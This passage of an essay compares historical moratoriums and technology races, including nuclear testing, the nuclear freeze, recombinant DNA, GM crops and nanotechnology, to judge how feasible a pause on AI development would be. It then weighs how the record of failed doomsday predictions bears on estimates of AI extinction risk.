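Public concern faded quickly after the 1963 test ban treaty. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in spring 1964, and the organization disbanded. The treaty had ended the most visible harm, which removed much of the pressure for further limits. A moratorium on AI that dealt only with the harms people notice, such as hacking, might have the same effect.

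### The freeze campaign

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s. The freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. More than 500,000 people attended a rally in New York's Central Park in June 1982. That autumn, voters in nine of ten states approved freeze resolutions, and national polls usually put support at around 70% or more. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983.

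President Ronald Reagan never agreed to a freeze. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield that would destroy incoming missiles, and Boyer thinks this undercut the freeze campaign by offering frightened people a technological solution. Reagan was re-elected the following year, winning 49 of the 50 states.

Graham studied arms control decisions between 1945 and 1980 and concluded that presidents can defy a majority of 50–59%, but that the political system acts on opinion once support reaches 70–79%. The nuclear freeze doesn't fit that rule. Many voters probably liked the idea but cared more about the economy or trusted Reagan to deal with the Soviet Union. Supporters of an AI moratorium can't count on a large majority in the polls to bring one about either.

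People still disagree about whether the campaign made any difference. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Admirers of the campaign say it pushed Reagan toward negotiations, while skeptics credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The political scientist John Mueller dismissed the "antinuclear frenzy" of those years. *Public mood*, a *Foreign Affairs* article from the period, found that most Americans opposed communism but did not want to confront the Soviet Union, and seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control. This suggests that the public may have made a treaty politically safe for Reagan without forcing him to seek one.

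### What *The Day After* changed

In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues say it affected opinion and policy.

The evidence is weaker than that. Researchers asked people before and after the broadcast how likely a nuclear war was, whether they expected to survive one, and which arms policies they supported. These studies generally found that how much people thought and worried about nuclear war changed more than the policies they wanted, and some found hardly any change. Many viewers were already afraid of nuclear war, and someone newly horrified by it could support either a freeze or a stronger deterrent.

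The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan. According to Slate, it depressed him for days, and his biographer Edmund Morris thought it might have pushed him toward missile defense. But Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative months before he saw the film, so at most it strengthened a view he already held.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain why a film about nuclear war could move people more easily than warnings about AI. Viewers in 1983 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions of people around the world remembered the bombing of their own cities, but nobody has a comparable memory of a superintelligence.

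### Scientists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Enthusiasts promised bacteria that would make insulin and other medicines. Critics feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert genes from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched precautions to risks. Riskier experiments,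 for example, would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

The public had little say in any of this, though the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976. A panel of residents then recommended allowing them with extra safeguards. The feared epidemic never came, and the American government gradually relaxed its rules. By 1982, diabetics were using insulin made by bacteria.

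This is the most encouraging precedent for a moratorium, because experts stopped before anyone was hurt and started again once they had rules. But the pause was easy, since it lasted only months and covered a few types of experiment. Almost everyone able to do them belonged to a small community of scientists who relied on the same journals and government grants, and few companies had money at stake yet.

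It also did not bind everyone. During the 1970s, the Soviet Union began a huge secret program to genetically engineer more dangerous germs for war, even though it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The scientists at Asilomar had deliberately left germ warfare out of their discussions.

### Europe stops modified crops and America plants them

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Seed companies promised bigger harvests and lower pesticide use, and some supporters said the crops would help feed the world. Opponents worried about allergies, modified genes spreading to wild plants, and a few companies controlling the food supply, but hardly anyone predicted human extinction.

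Europeans and Americans reacted differently to genetically modified crops. The first shipments of modified soybeans arrived in Europe the same year the British government admitted, after years of saying beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. By the end of the 1990s, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters in most European Union countries, and supermarkets were removing it from their shelves. In the United States, surveys found that many people did not realize they were eating it.

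From late 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Several governments said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing, though no law required them to. Approvals resumed after the rules came in, but very few European farmers grow modified crops even now. American farmers planted them on more than half of the country's soybean fields by 2000, and later on more than 90%. Large scientific reviews have since found no good evidence that the approved foods are less safe to eat than ordinary ones.

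The difference probably had a lot to do with who gained. Most of the profits went to farmers and seed companies, many of them American, while European shoppers got neither lower prices nor better food. Europe could also stop without giving up much, since its farmers kept importing modified soybeans as animal feed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays broke trade rules. By then, European consumers had made the crops hard to sell.

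### Nanotechnology and gray goo

Molecular nanotechnology inspired the purest version of the all-or-nothing belief before AI. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They would make goods extremely cheap and repair the cells of sick and aging people. He also warned that machines that copied themselves without limit could turn every living thing on Earth into more machines, a danger soon known as "gray goo".

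The computer scientist Bill Joy thought the danger was so serious that in 2000 he argued people should give up this kind of research. Governments did not follow his advice. That year President Bill Clinton announced a large program to fund nanotechnology, and other countries started their own. Most of the money went to new materials, coatings and electronics, which had little to do with Drexler's machines. Some chemists thought the machines were impossible, and Drexler later wrote that useful ones would not need to copy themselves.

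Surveys in the 2000s found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so they had no opinion to act on. Those who did give a view tended to expect more benefit than harm. A campaign group called for a moratorium on products containing tiny particles, but its concern was that the particles might be toxic. No government declared a moratorium, and nobody has built Drexler's machines.

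This case offers little evidence on whether hearing about both extremes makes people want speed or a halt, because the message never reached most of the public. It does suggest that not many people care about a frightening idea until there is something they can see or use. Drexler had no working machine to show anyone, while AI companies have products that more than a billion people use.

### What separated halts from races

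The table compares the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered.

| Case | Military rivalry | Visible harm | Narrow, checkable thing to stop | Who gained most from continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945–50 | Strong | In Japan | No | Armed forces | Race |
| Nuclear tests in the air, 1958–63 | Strong | Fallout | Yes | Weapons designers, who could test underground | Moratorium, then treaty |
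| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Strong | None new | Partly | Armed forces and weapons companies | No freeze |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Hidden | None | Yes | The scientists themselves | Short moratorium |
| Modified crops in Europe | None | None confirmed | Yes | Mostly foreign companies | Moratorium of over five years |
| Modified crops in the United States | None | None confirmed | Yes | American farmers and companies | Rapid adoption |
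| Molecular nanotechnology | Slight | None | No | Nobody yet | No moratorium |

Military rivalry made halts harder but not impossible. The test ban came at one of the most dangerous times of the Cold War, and in 1922 the major naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Both agreements covered things that a rival could see or count.

Having a narrow target looks more important, since every halt in the table had one. But it wasn't enough on its own. American regulators could have held back genetically modified crops as easily as Europeans did, but they had less reason to because American companies sold the seed and few voters complained.

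Visible harm seems to matter mainly when the public has to push a reluctant government. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter, but these scientists controlled the work and could stop it themselves. Parents who worried about strontium-90 from nuclear tests had to press governments to stop testing.

AI has some features of both groups. The United States and China are rivals, and the companies that would have to pause expect enormous profits from continuing. But training the most powerful systems takes huge data centers, which inspectors could find and check much more easily than a small laboratory. A moratorium on the largest training runs would therefore resemble the test ban more than a general promise to make AI safe would. It would also share the test ban's weakness if companies could make the same progress in ways the agreement allowed.

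These comparisons are rough. There are only seven cases, and four conditions that can each be present or absent allow 16 combinations, so someone could easily find a pattern by chance. Other examples, such as human cloning or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, could support a different conclusion. Famous cases may also be unusual. None of these technologies could make plans or help design its own successor, so a pause in AI might be more urgent or harder to enforce than a pause in any of them.

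### The argument from failed prophecies

Warnings of doom have a poor record, and some people think this is a good reason to doubt the latest one. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2026) reviews predictions that became popular after the First World War. People expected the bombing of cities, worldwide radiation, nuclear winter (a long freeze caused by smoke from burning cities), overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, or global warming to end civilization, but none has.

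Landau-Taylor thinks the predictions spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that could destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then go from saying it could happen to saying it will happen soon, and activists and journalists drop whatever caveats remain. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. He accepts that each prediction should still be judged on its own merits, and that technology has become more destructive since 1918.

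How much should this record lower someone's belief that AI will kill everyone? A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea. Suppose a woman starts out with no idea how often such predictions come true and then sees n of them fail. She should give the next one a chance of

1/(n + 2).

After seven failures, the chance is 1/9, or about 11%. But worldwide radiation and nuclear winter were predicted to follow a large nuclear war, which has not happened, and it is too early to judge the worst forecasts about global warming. Without those three, there are four clear failures, and the chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

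The rule overestimates the prophets' chance of being right, because it starts at 50% before any failures. If she starts at 10% instead, as though she had already seen eight failures, four more would lower her estimate to about 7%, and seven more, rather than four, would lower it to about 6%. The record is therefore a good reason to be less worried, but a 6% risk would still be too high for many of the people in Jones's economic models. She would need arguments about AI itself to bring her estimate close to zero.

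It also matters why a prediction failed. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to list the failed ones. But most of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list would have left survivors, so the fact that they didn't happen still counts as evidence. Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. He notes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and he credits technology for the cleanup. But governments would have had less reason to impose those rules if nobody had warned about pollution.

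Predictions of utopia have been no more accurate than predictions of doom. Atomic energy did not end work or cure most cancers, and no one has built a machine that makes goods atom by atom. Someone who uses this record to discount the warnings about AI should discount the promises too, which may leave her choice between acceleration and a moratorium unchanged. But she should be less confident that AI will either kill everyone or solve everything, because every technology discussed here has so far had real benefits or dangers that were smaller or slower to arrive than people on either side predicted.
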